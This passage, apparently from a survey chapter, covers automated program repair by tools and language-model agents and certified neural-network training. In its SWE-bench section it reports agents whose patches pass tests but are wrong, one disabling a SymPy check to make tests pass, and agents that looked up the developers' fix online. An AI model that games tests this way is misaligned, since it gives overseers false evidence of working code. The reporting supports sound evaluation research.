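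Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added a test to expose each bad patch, and ran the tool again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. The tests made wrong patches easier to detect, but the edits GenProg could make seldom included a correct one. A later system, SPR, searched a richer set of edits that contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. Only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's search space. Prophet, which ranks candidate patches by features learned from human-written patches, repaired 14 defects correctly.

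### Repair by language models

A language model can write any code, so the correct patch is always among its possible outputs. Most current tools are agents, language models that search a code base, edit files and run commands in a loop. An agent usually starts from a written bug report, finds the fault by reading the code and may test its own changes. Researchers then score the patch with tests that the agent is not supposed to see.

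The most widely used benchmark has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from Python projects. Each task comes from a real change by the project's developers, and an agent succeeds if its patch passes the tests in the files they modified. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's complete test suite on the passing patches of three agents, and on average 7.8% failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and found that 29.6% behaved differently. A difference need not be a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

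One of their examples repeats the GenProg pattern. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a check that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. In a mode that postpones evaluation, the check also rejected ordinary points. An agent's patch switched the check off in that mode, so SymPy accepted points with imaginary coordinates as well as ordinary ones. The developers had corrected the check instead.

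Later work with more demanding tests found more errors. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. In one task, 25 patches worked if a database password was text but failed if it was a number, a case the original test did not cover.

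The gap is wider for vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker can exploit. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 security-relevant bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. They checked separately whether each patch stopped the known crash and whether it passed the tests the developers had written with their own fix.

| Model | Stops the known crash | Passes the developers' tests | Crash-stopping patches that fail the developers' tests |
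|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

A patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. PHP's `range` function crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])`, which mixes a number with an empty list. A defensive patch that raises an error unless both arguments are strings stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests. But `range` is supposed to accept a number together with a numeric string, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, and the patched function raises an error on that call too.

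Le and colleagues also varied how much the agent knew about the failure. For the Go projects, showing Sonnet 4.0 a short program that triggered the bug raised the share of crashes it stopped from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. This evidence mostly helped the agent remove the symptom. The trigger contains little information about what the code should do on similar inputs.

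With web search enabled, one agent looked up the developers' fix and reproduced its approach. Another found the same change in the project's history. Both patches passed every test, but neither run measured the agent's ability to repair unfamiliar code.

A correct fix can also fail a test because the test is flawed. When OpenAI explained why it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it described tests so specific that they could reject correct fixes, and bug reports that could reasonably be read in several ways although the tests accepted only one. The same caution applies to Le and colleagues' results, since a developers' test may require a choice that isn't in the bug report.

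METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers, the people who decide what enters a code base, would reject roughly half of the passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit, because maintainers can reject code that behaves correctly and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. In these studies, about 11% to 44% of passing patches fail a stricter check, depending on the tasks, the agents and how thorough the assessors are. Maintainers reject a larger share, but they judge more than whether the code behaves correctly.

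### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test systems that both find and fix bugs. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the organisers checked patches by hand afterwards, so a patch that only passed the tests did not count.

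DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them. The patched vulnerabilities were 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152. DARPA also counted 18 real, unplanted vulnerabilities and 11 patches for them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the competition's records, counted 25 real vulnerabilities and 12 patches.

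Zhang and colleagues also gave two simpler agents a triggering input for each planted vulnerability and had experts review the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts found that 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code, a general coding agent, were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval, a minimal repair agent. Some patches stopped an infinite loop by adding a fixed limit on repetitions, without correcting the condition that kept the loop going. Others fixed one route to the faulty code and left another open. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

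The two top-ranked teams did better, with 16% and 21% of their submitted patches wrong. Systems with accurate patches tended to test each patch on several bug-triggering inputs, run the patched program on many random inputs, or ask a language model to criticise the fix. These checks partly make up for the verifier that ordinary program repair lacks, but they cannot prove that a patch is right.

Some systems also repaired errors they had not triggered. In one program, the same memory error appeared at five places in a long function, and three systems patched instances for which they had no triggering input because they recognised the pattern. But every system and both simpler agents failed on seven planted Java vulnerabilities. Four of these were infinite loops, which are hard to locate because the program never crashes at a particular line.

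### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partner organisations, to find vulnerabilities in important software using its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company also scans open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. The November figures below come from its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and the May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

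| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, 3,225 of the reported findings had gone straight to maintainers without outside review, often at the maintainers' request, so the reported findings are not all drawn from the confirmed ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives separate figures for serious bugs, those rated high or critical. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported to them.

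Some coverage in November gave a much lower number of fixes than the dashboard's 629. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reported that Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings listed 217 entries as fixed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, pointed out that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since its previous update, and called the result a staggering failure. But VulnCheck had itself noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 patches when the ledger showed 202. By the dashboard's count, maintainers released 208 more patches over the next two months. The ledger evidently lags behind, so 629 is the better figure.

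### Why so few findings have patches

Even 629 patches are few compared with 37,966 candidates, but most of the gap arises before anyone can attempt a repair. About 32,900 candidates were not among those reported to maintainers. Some are duplicates, but most are still waiting for human review, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step. Anthropic has also confirmed bugs that it has not yet reported because neither it nor its partners have had the capacity.

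Among the 5,087 findings that reached maintainers, about 12% had patches, twice the share in May. Disclosure rules explain some of the unpatched findings, because Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it makes a vulnerability public, and in May most reports were still early in that period. By the autumn, the rules explained less, since some serious reports had passed the deadline without a public disclosure. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* describes a shorter limit for reports sent from January 2027, which puts pressure on maintainers without increasing their number.

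The dashboard probably misses some fixes, because maintainers sometimes repair a vulnerability without announcing it, and Anthropic can then only find the fix by scanning the code.

Other reports call for no patch. Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined by November, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers may choose not to fix. Discussing the May figures, Help Net Security adds that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, so the unreviewed ones may be less reliable. By November the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, assessed reports from a newer Anthropic service that sends findings without human review. Of 34 published reports, they judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, accepted 6 as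 low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess 9.

Mistaken severity ratings make the problem worse, because maintainers with little time need to know what to fix first. The model overstated the severity of 13 of 27 early vulnerabilities with public identifiers. It rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running long tasks, as critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

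The remaining factor is how difficult the flaw is to fix. Anthropic reported in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but it did not separate the time spent designing and testing a patch from the time a report spent in a queue. Some repairs are hard for reasons outside the code. Correcting a flaw in an internet protocol may mean changing the published standard, and software in critical infrastructure is slow to update even when a patch exists. Anthropic expects both kinds of repair to take longer than its new deadlines allow.

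### When the owner makes the repair

Organisations that repaired their own software fixed vulnerabilities much faster than open-source projects did. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies being able to change their own code at once, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside and must fit them around other work. Several of these volunteers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

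The contrast is good evidence that staffing, ownership and procedure govern how quickly a known vulnerability is fixed, but poor evidence of how hard repair itself is. The open-source totals mix bugs that someone tried to fix with many more that nobody has tried to fix, and the totals for Firefox and Claude Security count successes without giving the number of attempts. The AI Cyber Challenge comes closer to measuring difficulty, because its systems could start on a patch as soon as they found a bug, and they patched all but 11 of the 54 bugs they found. But about half of the planted bugs needed only simple, well-known fixes, and several teams lost points to server crashes and software faults unrelated to repair.

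The Glasswing totals don't show how many patches were correct, either. The dashboard counts a vulnerability as patched once maintainers release a fix, and Anthropic reports no independent check of the 2,100 patches made with Claude Security. The owners had to approve each of those patches, which should catch some mistakes. Opus 4.7 is also the model Le and colleagues used when they found that a third of the patches that stopped a crash failed the developers' own tests.

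## Training networks so that they can be proved correct

Certified training makes the proof part of training, whereas repair starts with a finished model and a known fault. At every training step, the software calculates a guaranteed bound on the worst output over the whole input set, then adjusts the weights to improve that bound. Like provable repair, certified training requires a precisely stated property. Most research has been on the robustness of image classifiers, because that property is easy to state for any image.

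### Training on a bound

The usual way to calculate the bound is interval bound propagation, which carries a range for every number through the network, one layer at a time. Each range has a centre and a radius (half its width). If the inputs to an affine layer have centres c and radii r, and the layer has weights W and biases b, its outputs have

centres Wc + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A weight of −3, for example, flips a range and makes it three times as wide. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it turns a range from l to u into the range from

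max(0, l) to max(0, u).

The midpoint and half-width of this range go into the next layer.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and so does the final output. This proves that the output is non-negative for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range, with little more computation than running the network twice.

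The one-parameter model f(x) = θ − x is an affine layer with weight −1 and bias θ. Inputs from 0 to 1 have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so the output has centre θ − 0.5 and radius 0.5, and its lower bound is θ − 1. To train for f(x) ≥ 0, we can minimise the loss max(0, 1 − θ). From θ = 0, gradient descent in steps of 0.1 reaches θ = 1 after ten steps and stops there because the loss is zero. The loss is positive for every θ at which some input fails, so gradient descent cannot stop earlier, whereas the counterexample-guided loop could stall at θ = 1/2.

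The model must also do its job, and this second goal can interfere. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe a common combination, in which training minimises

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (bound loss)

and κ falls from 1 towards 0. If the ordinary loss is |θ|, the minimum is at θ = 0 when κ is above 1/2 and at θ = 1 when κ is below 1/2. Training therefore secures the property only if the bound loss has enough weight, as with the penalties in SpecRepair.

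For an image classifier, the input set is a box containing every image that differs from a training image by at most ε in each pixel. The software calculates a lower bound on the right label's score and an upper bound on every other label's score, then uses these worst-case scores in the usual classification loss. If the lower bound exceeds all the upper bounds, the network labels every image in the box correctly. Developers usually start with ε = 0 and raise it gradually, because the ranges in an untrained network can become very large.

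### When a correct network fails the proof

Intervals can be too wide to prove a true property. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, but its computed interval can be wider. A verifier can narrow the intervals by splitting the input range, whereas training on the interval bound changes the network itself.

Suppose both terms have weight a, so the network computes a·ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(x) for x from 0 to 1. The output must be at least −0.6. The interval lower bound is −a, so the loss is max(0, a − 0.6). Starting from a = 1, training shrinks a to 0.6. The network still outputs 0 for every input, but now the interval proof succeeds.

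Certified training thus produces networks that satisfy the property and are also easy to verify. But it may shrink useful weights, which can make the network less accurate without making it more robust. This problem gets worse with depth. Mao and colleagues cite findings that the error in the interval bounds grows exponentially with the number of layers, which is one reason to make such networks wider instead of deeper.

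### Training on attacks

Adversarial training uses actual violations instead of bounds. For each training image, an attack searches the box for an altered image with a high loss, and the network trains on that image. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to the box whenever a step leaves it.

The loss at the altered image can never exceed the worst loss in the box, and the interval loss can never be below it:

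attack loss ≤ worst loss ≤ interval loss.

A low attack loss therefore does not prove that the network is correct on the other images in the box. In the one-parameter model, an attack that always returned x = 0.5 would give the loss max(0, 0.5 − θ). Training would stop at θ = 0.5, where half of the inputs still fail. A gradient attack would easily find x = 1 in this model, but it may miss the worst input of a deep network.

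Adversarially trained networks withstand known attacks well, but verifiers can prove very little about them. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) measured this on small photographs from CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. An adversarially trained network labelled 88.2% of unaltered test images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 73.3%. Given ten minutes per image, a verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500. It certified 64.4% for a network with the same architecture but certified training. For changes of up to 8/255, the certified shares were 0% and 35.8%, respectively.

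The result was less extreme on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of slightly larger photographs. For changes of up to 1/255, the verifier certified 17.4% of the images for the adversarially trained network and 32.6% for the other. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that a verifier allowed 1,000 seconds per image certified none of the first ten images for any of the paper's adversarially trained networks, including one for TinyImageNet. Ten images are too few to contradict De Palma's figure, since a verifier that certifies 17.4% of images would certify none of ten about 15% of the time.

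Many of the uncertified images may be robust, but nobody can tell which. For networks that have never trained on altered images, the main obstacle is their lack of robustness. Melis and colleagues trained a network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to imitate a robust one. The resulting network withstood attacks on 30.7% of test images at 2/255 and 0.5% at 8/255, so no verifier could certify more than that.

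### Why looser bounds often train better

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that training with tighter bounds can produce worse networks, even though tighter bounds reject fewer correct networks. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeated this with several kinds of bound. They could certify 86.8% of test images with intervals, but only 70.2% with CROWN, a tighter method that bounds each node by linear functions of earlier nodes.

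They also proved that the optimisation causes the problem. Any network that can be proved correct with one kind of bound can also be proved correct with a strictly tighter kind. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with the tighter bounds, but gradient descent often does worse. Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons.

A tight bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. Consider ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x from −1 to 1. Its true minimum is 1 for any w between −1 and 1. To get a lower bound, CROWN replaces ReLU(z) with either 0 or z, whichever fits better over the range of z. As w rises past 0, CROWN switches from 0 to z, and the bound drops from 1 to w, which is close to 0. The gradient does not reflect this drop. The interval bound stays at 1 throughout, and Jovanović and colleagues prove that interval bounds never jump.

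The other reason is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. As the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval bounds change in straight segments, while CROWN's bounds change as ratios of polynomials. For a network with three affine layers of 100 nodes each, the researchers' formula allows these polynomials to have degrees of up to 60,000. Such functions have many local optima where gradient descent can get stuck.

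This explanation fits the results, but the researchers could not measure how much each factor contributes. Altering bounds to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity often made another property worse, and none of the altered bounds outperformed intervals. Loose intervals also matter less during training than in a proof about a fixed network, because training can change the network until the intervals fit it, as it did with the weight a.

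Tighter bounds can still help when combined with intervals. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the earlier layers and CROWN for the final output, and it can shift towards intervals as training proceeds. After careful tuning on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues certified 60.9% of images with CROWN-IBP at 2/255, compared with 56.0% for intervals alone, but it had no such advantage at 8/255.

### Combining attacks with bounds

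The attack loss is usually too optimistic and the interval loss too pessimistic. The most successful recent methods for ReLU networks aim between them.

SABR first runs an attack, then calculates interval bounds over a small box around the result instead of over the whole input set. The smaller box produces less exaggerated ranges, but the bound no longer covers every input. In the one-parameter model, suppose the attack returns x = 0.5 and the small box has a fifth of the full radius. The box then runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the loss is max(0, 0.6 − θ), so training can stop at θ = 0.6 even though every input above 0.6 still fails.

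Another method, MTL-IBP, averages the two losses:

(1 − α) · (attack loss) + α · (interval loss).

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is training on intervals. De Palma calls a loss expressive if it moves continuously from one to the other as α rises, without decreasing. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a variant, CC-IBP, that averages the score differences and then calculates a single loss from the result. TAPS instead uses intervals for the network's earlier layers and an attack for the later ones, so that the two errors partly cancel.

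Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains a new network to reproduce the inputs to the teacher's last layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to give an attacked image the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the original. Both methods use a separate interval loss that keeps the new network easy to verify.

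The interval loss needs little weight. Melis and colleagues lowered this weight, α, from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered images and under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply as α fell further.

### Accuracy gained and given up

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the label is correct and a proof shows that no allowed change to the image alters it. Mao and colleagues report that the seven-layer network used in most of these studies reaches a standard accuracy of 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and 48.0% on TinyImageNet with ordinary training. The last column shows how many percentage points each method's standard accuracy falls below these figures. "Retuned" marks results for which Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for better training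 settings.

| Data set and largest pixel change | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.6% | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 82.0% | 64.1% | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals alone, retuned | 51.0% | 35.4% | 40.3 |
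| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% | 7.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.8% | 27.9% | 4.2 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.8% | 30.7% | 8.2 |

Accuracy and the share of images with proofs both depend heavily on the size of the change. At 2/255, standard accuracy falls by roughly a tenth, and nearly two thirds of the images have a proof. At 8/255, which is still only about 3% of the brightness scale, the network mislabels almost half of the unaltered images, and about a third of all images have a proof.

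Better verifiers would hardly improve these figures, because the networks misclassify most of the uncertified images under attack. At 2/255, the AD-CERT network withstood attacks on 68.4% of the images and the verifier certified 65.1%, which left about 3% undecided. At 8/255, less than 1% were undecided. For the adversarially trained teachers, nearly every image that withstood the attacks remained undecided. With certified training, most of the images that withstand attacks can now be certified.

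At 8/255, there has been little progress for years. Training on intervals alone, a method from 2018, comes within half a percentage point of AD-CERT when properly tuned. De Palma suspects that the cause is a fundamental limitation of ReLU networks. SortNet does better because it belongs to a different family of networks, whose architecture limits how fast their output can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) surveys this family.

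Small differences in the table mean little, because Kaulen and colleagues found that repeating the same training with different random numbers could shift results by about half a percentage point. They also chose training settings by their results on the test images, a common but faulty practice. When they chose settings on separate images, the trade-offs were consistently worse at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. They conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated performance on new images, and their own retuned figures have the same bias.

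### Training for other properties

Interval bounds can work for any property with a satisfaction function, but someone has to turn the property into a loss. A differentiable logic does this automatically by translating each part of a logical formula into arithmetic. The result measures how badly the network violates the formula. In DL2, for example, "a ≤ b" becomes max(0, a − b), "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

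Property 8 of ACAS Xu allows the advisory to be either clear of conflict or weak left. Let p be the amount by which the clear-of-conflict score exceeds the lowest score, and q the same amount for weak left. DL2 can express the property as the loss p × q, which is zero when either advisory has the lowest score. Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program could not express this choice.

The formula must also hold for every input, and the software usually handles this by sampling inputs or searching for bad ones. Training with a differentiable logic therefore has the same weakness as adversarial training, since a loss of zero on the chosen inputs does not prove that the formula holds for the rest. Calculating the formula from interval bounds instead would make a loss of zero a proof, but training might never reach zero.

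A developer who writes the property once for training and again for the verifier may also end up with two different properties. Cordeiro and colleagues report that this has happened even with robustness. For instance, a network can satisfy a limit on how much its scores may change and still assign a different label when two scores are close.

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues describe a language designed to prevent this. The developer writes one specification in ordinary units such as metres. The Vehicle compiler turns it into a training loss, a set of queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They proved that the loss and the queries express the same property. They say that training on the loss does not guarantee that the network satisfies the property, and that guaranteeing it is still an open problem.

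Their example is a controller for a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a wind blowing from the side. At each time step, a small network receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position, x and p, and outputs a change v in its sideways speed. Each reading may be wrong by up to 0.25 metres, and the wind speed may shift by up to 1 unit per step. The network must satisfy

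−1.25 < v + 2x − p < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. The expression 2x − p is roughly where the car would be at the next step if its sideways speed stayed the same, so the network has to steer against any drift.

The researchers proved in Agda that any controller satisfying this condition keeps the car on the road. Marabou checked the condition for the trained network, and the two proofs together show that the car never leaves the road under the assumptions about the wind and the sensor. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy because a real controller would have other goals and a much more complicated environment.

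### The proof after training

Certified training rarely removes the need for a verifier. The most accurate methods train on losses that may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is correct. Even a pure interval loss covers only the input sets used in training, and later training steps may undo what earlier ones achieved. Verification can be slow. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their best MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change which networks were best.

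For the car controller, one proof covers every reading within the stated limits. An image classifier needs a separate proof for each image, and a proof for a training image does not cover a new photograph outside that image's box. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often did much better on training images than on new ones, and they had to restrain the weights more strongly to close the gap. Certified accuracy on test images estimates how often a proof will succeed on similar new images. For a new image, a verifier can prove that small changes will not alter the label, but it cannot prove that the label is right.

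Size is the other main restriction. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma's method reached a standard accuracy of 28.6% and a certified accuracy of 14.1% for changes of up to 1/255. Most of these results come from one seven-layer architecture. *Position* (2025) adds that until very recently such methods could barely handle nonlinear functions other than ReLU.

Bound calculations now work on much larger networks. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) calculated bounds tighter than intervals for VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million nodes. It has 14 times as many nodes as the largest network that any earlier tool they tested could finish with the same kind of bound. For each architecture, their software works out once which nodes each bound depends on, then reuses the result when the weights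 or the input set change. The bounds may still be too loose to prove a useful property. The work also concerns networks that have already been trained, whereas certified training would have to recalculate the bounds after every change to the weights.

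## Guarantees from the form of a model or the derivation of a program

Certified training makes a network more likely to satisfy a property, but a verifier must still confirm that it does. Some models need no such check because their form rules out violations, whatever their parameter values. Programmers can similarly derive a program from its specification, so that the code comes with a proof that it is correct.

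### A parameter that cannot be wrong

The one-parameter model f(x) = θ − x satisfies f(x) ≥ 0 for all inputs from 0 to 1 exactly when θ is at least 1. Suppose the developer writes θ = 1 + e^φ and trains φ instead of θ. Since e^φ is positive for every real number φ, θ always exceeds 1, and

∀φ ∀x: 1 + e^φ − x ≥ 0.

Here the property holds for every φ, so the model satisfies it even if training stops early or uses bad data, whereas repair has to find one θ that works for every x.

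This formula excludes θ = 1, the best value if the developer wants θ as small as possible. Training can only approach it by driving φ towards minus infinity. Writing θ = 1 + φ² instead would allow θ = 1. A larger difficulty is that the developer had to know in advance which values of θ are valid, and nobody can describe the valid parameters of an ACAS Xu network so simply. For larger networks, developers therefore choose a smaller set of weights that is easy to describe and certain to be valid, and give up the valid networks outside it.

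### Monotone networks

A monotone network's output never falls when an input rises. A lender might want a credit score to have this property, so that a higher income never counts against an applicant. A network is monotone if every weight is non-negative and every activation function is non-decreasing. Raising an input then cannot lower any number in the first layer, so it cannot lower any number in the second, and so on to the output. To keep a weight w non-negative, the developer can train an unconstrained parameter v and set w = v². If the score must not fall as income rises but may fall as debt rises, the first-layer weights on debt can have any sign.

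When a network is monotone in all its inputs, its lowest output over a box is at the corner where every input is lowest. Running the network once at that corner therefore proves a lower bound for the entire box. The interval bounds used in certified training are also exact for such a network.

The restriction on the weights also limits what the network can compute. With ReLU activations and non-negative weights, its graph can only bend upwards, so it cannot compute the monotone function min(x, 1), which rises to 1 and then levels off. Adding a second activation function, −ReLU(−z), which is also non-decreasing but bends downwards, fixes this. The network can then compute min(x, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

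### Networks with a speed limit

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. To build a 1-Lipschitz ReLU network, a developer can find the largest factor by which each weight matrix stretches any vector and, if that factor exceeds 1, divide the matrix by it. Neither the matrices nor the ReLUs then increase the distance between two vectors, so the whole network doesn't either.

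This gives a quick proof of robustness. Suppose the two highest scores differ by m. The label can change only if that gap closes, and the shortest way to close it is to lower the top score by m/2 and raise the other by m/2. The list of scores then moves a distance of

√((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2.

The input must move at least as far as the scores do, so no smaller change can alter the label. If m = 0.5, each score has to move by 0.25, and the label cannot change within a radius of about 0.35. This certificate takes one ordinary run of the network, whereas the verifiers in certified training may need many minutes per image. Only the limit on how fast the scores can change holds for every setting of the weights. The radius depends on the gap, which can be tiny in a badly trained network, and the label can still be wrong.

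Preventing each layer from stretching distances can also make simple functions hard to represent. A network can compute the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer's weights, 1 and −1, stretch distances by √2, and the second layer's weights, 1 and 1, can stretch them by the same factor. Dividing both layers' weights by √2 meets the limit, but the network then computes |x|/2.

Replacing ReLU with sorting avoids the loss. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, and the activation puts the larger number first, which gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. Output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then produce exactly |x|, and no layer increases the distance between two inputs. The image classifier SortNet also uses sorting, with distance measured by the largest change to any pixel.

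### Projecting the output

A developer can also leave the network unrestricted and add a final layer that moves each unacceptable output to the nearest acceptable one, an operation called projection. Suppose two outputs divide a power supply and can add up to at most 1. If the network outputs 0.8 and 0.6, the layer subtracts 0.2 from each and returns 0.6 and 0.4. If the acceptable outputs form a convex set with flat faces, the layer solves a small quadratic program for each input.

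Projection turns the one-parameter model into max(0, θ − x), which is non-negative for every θ. But with θ = 0, it outputs 0 for every input, which satisfies the requirement but carries no information. Training may also stall there, because the gradient with respect to θ is zero at every input above 0.

Property 3 of ACAS Xu is harder to enforce by projection. It holds if any of the four turn advisories scores better than "clear of conflict", so the acceptable scores do not form a convex set.

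### Rearranging the scores

Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, handle such properties with a layer that changes the order of the scores. It accepts any property that combines a condition on the input with "and" and "or" statements about which scores exceed which. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties have this form. The tenth limits the value of a score. When the network's output violates a property, the self-correcting layer works as follows:

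1. It finds the properties that apply to the current input and combines their requirements.
2. It lists the alternative ways to meet them, starting with those that let the network's top choice stay on top.
3. It discards any alternative that contains a contradiction, such as A above B and B above A.
4. It rearranges the network's own scores to fit the first alternative that remains.

In Leino and colleagues' version of ACAS Xu, the highest score wins. Suppose the scores are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, with clear of conflict first. Property 2 forbids clear of conflict from ranking last, so it must outrank at least one other advisory. The layer meets this requirement by putting clear of conflict above the third advisory, and returns 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500. The second advisory still has the highest score, 900, so the aircraft gets the same advice as before.

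The corrected output provably satisfies the properties for every setting of the weights. If the properties contradict each other at some input, the layer gives no answer for that input. The layer also provably changes the top choice only when no ordering permitted by the properties would keep it. So if the properties always permit the right answer, adding the layer cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one.

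The layer made all 36 faulty ACAS Xu networks satisfy the nine properties. On 5,000 sampled inputs per network, the corrected networks gave the same advice as the originals in 100.0% of cases, compared with 94.4% for ART, a method that trains for the properties. The correction took 0.26 milliseconds on ACAS Xu and at most 0.82 milliseconds in the main tests, which included a large image classifier. This time does not depend on the size of the network, but it does depend on the properties, because their alternatives multiply. For example, three properties with four alternatives each can give 64 combinations.

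The layer has access to only one input and one output at a time, so the property must be decidable from that pair. Robustness does not meet this requirement because it compares the labels of different images, and the absence of collisions does not meet it because it depends on more than one advisory.

### Shields

A shield uses a model of the environment to check each of a program's actions before it takes effect, and replaces any that could make a later failure unavoidable. Shields are common in reinforcement learning, where the program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

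Consider a cart d metres from a wall, moving at v metres per step. At each step the agent can raise the speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, and the cart then moves forward by its new speed. If it brakes from now on, it covers

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

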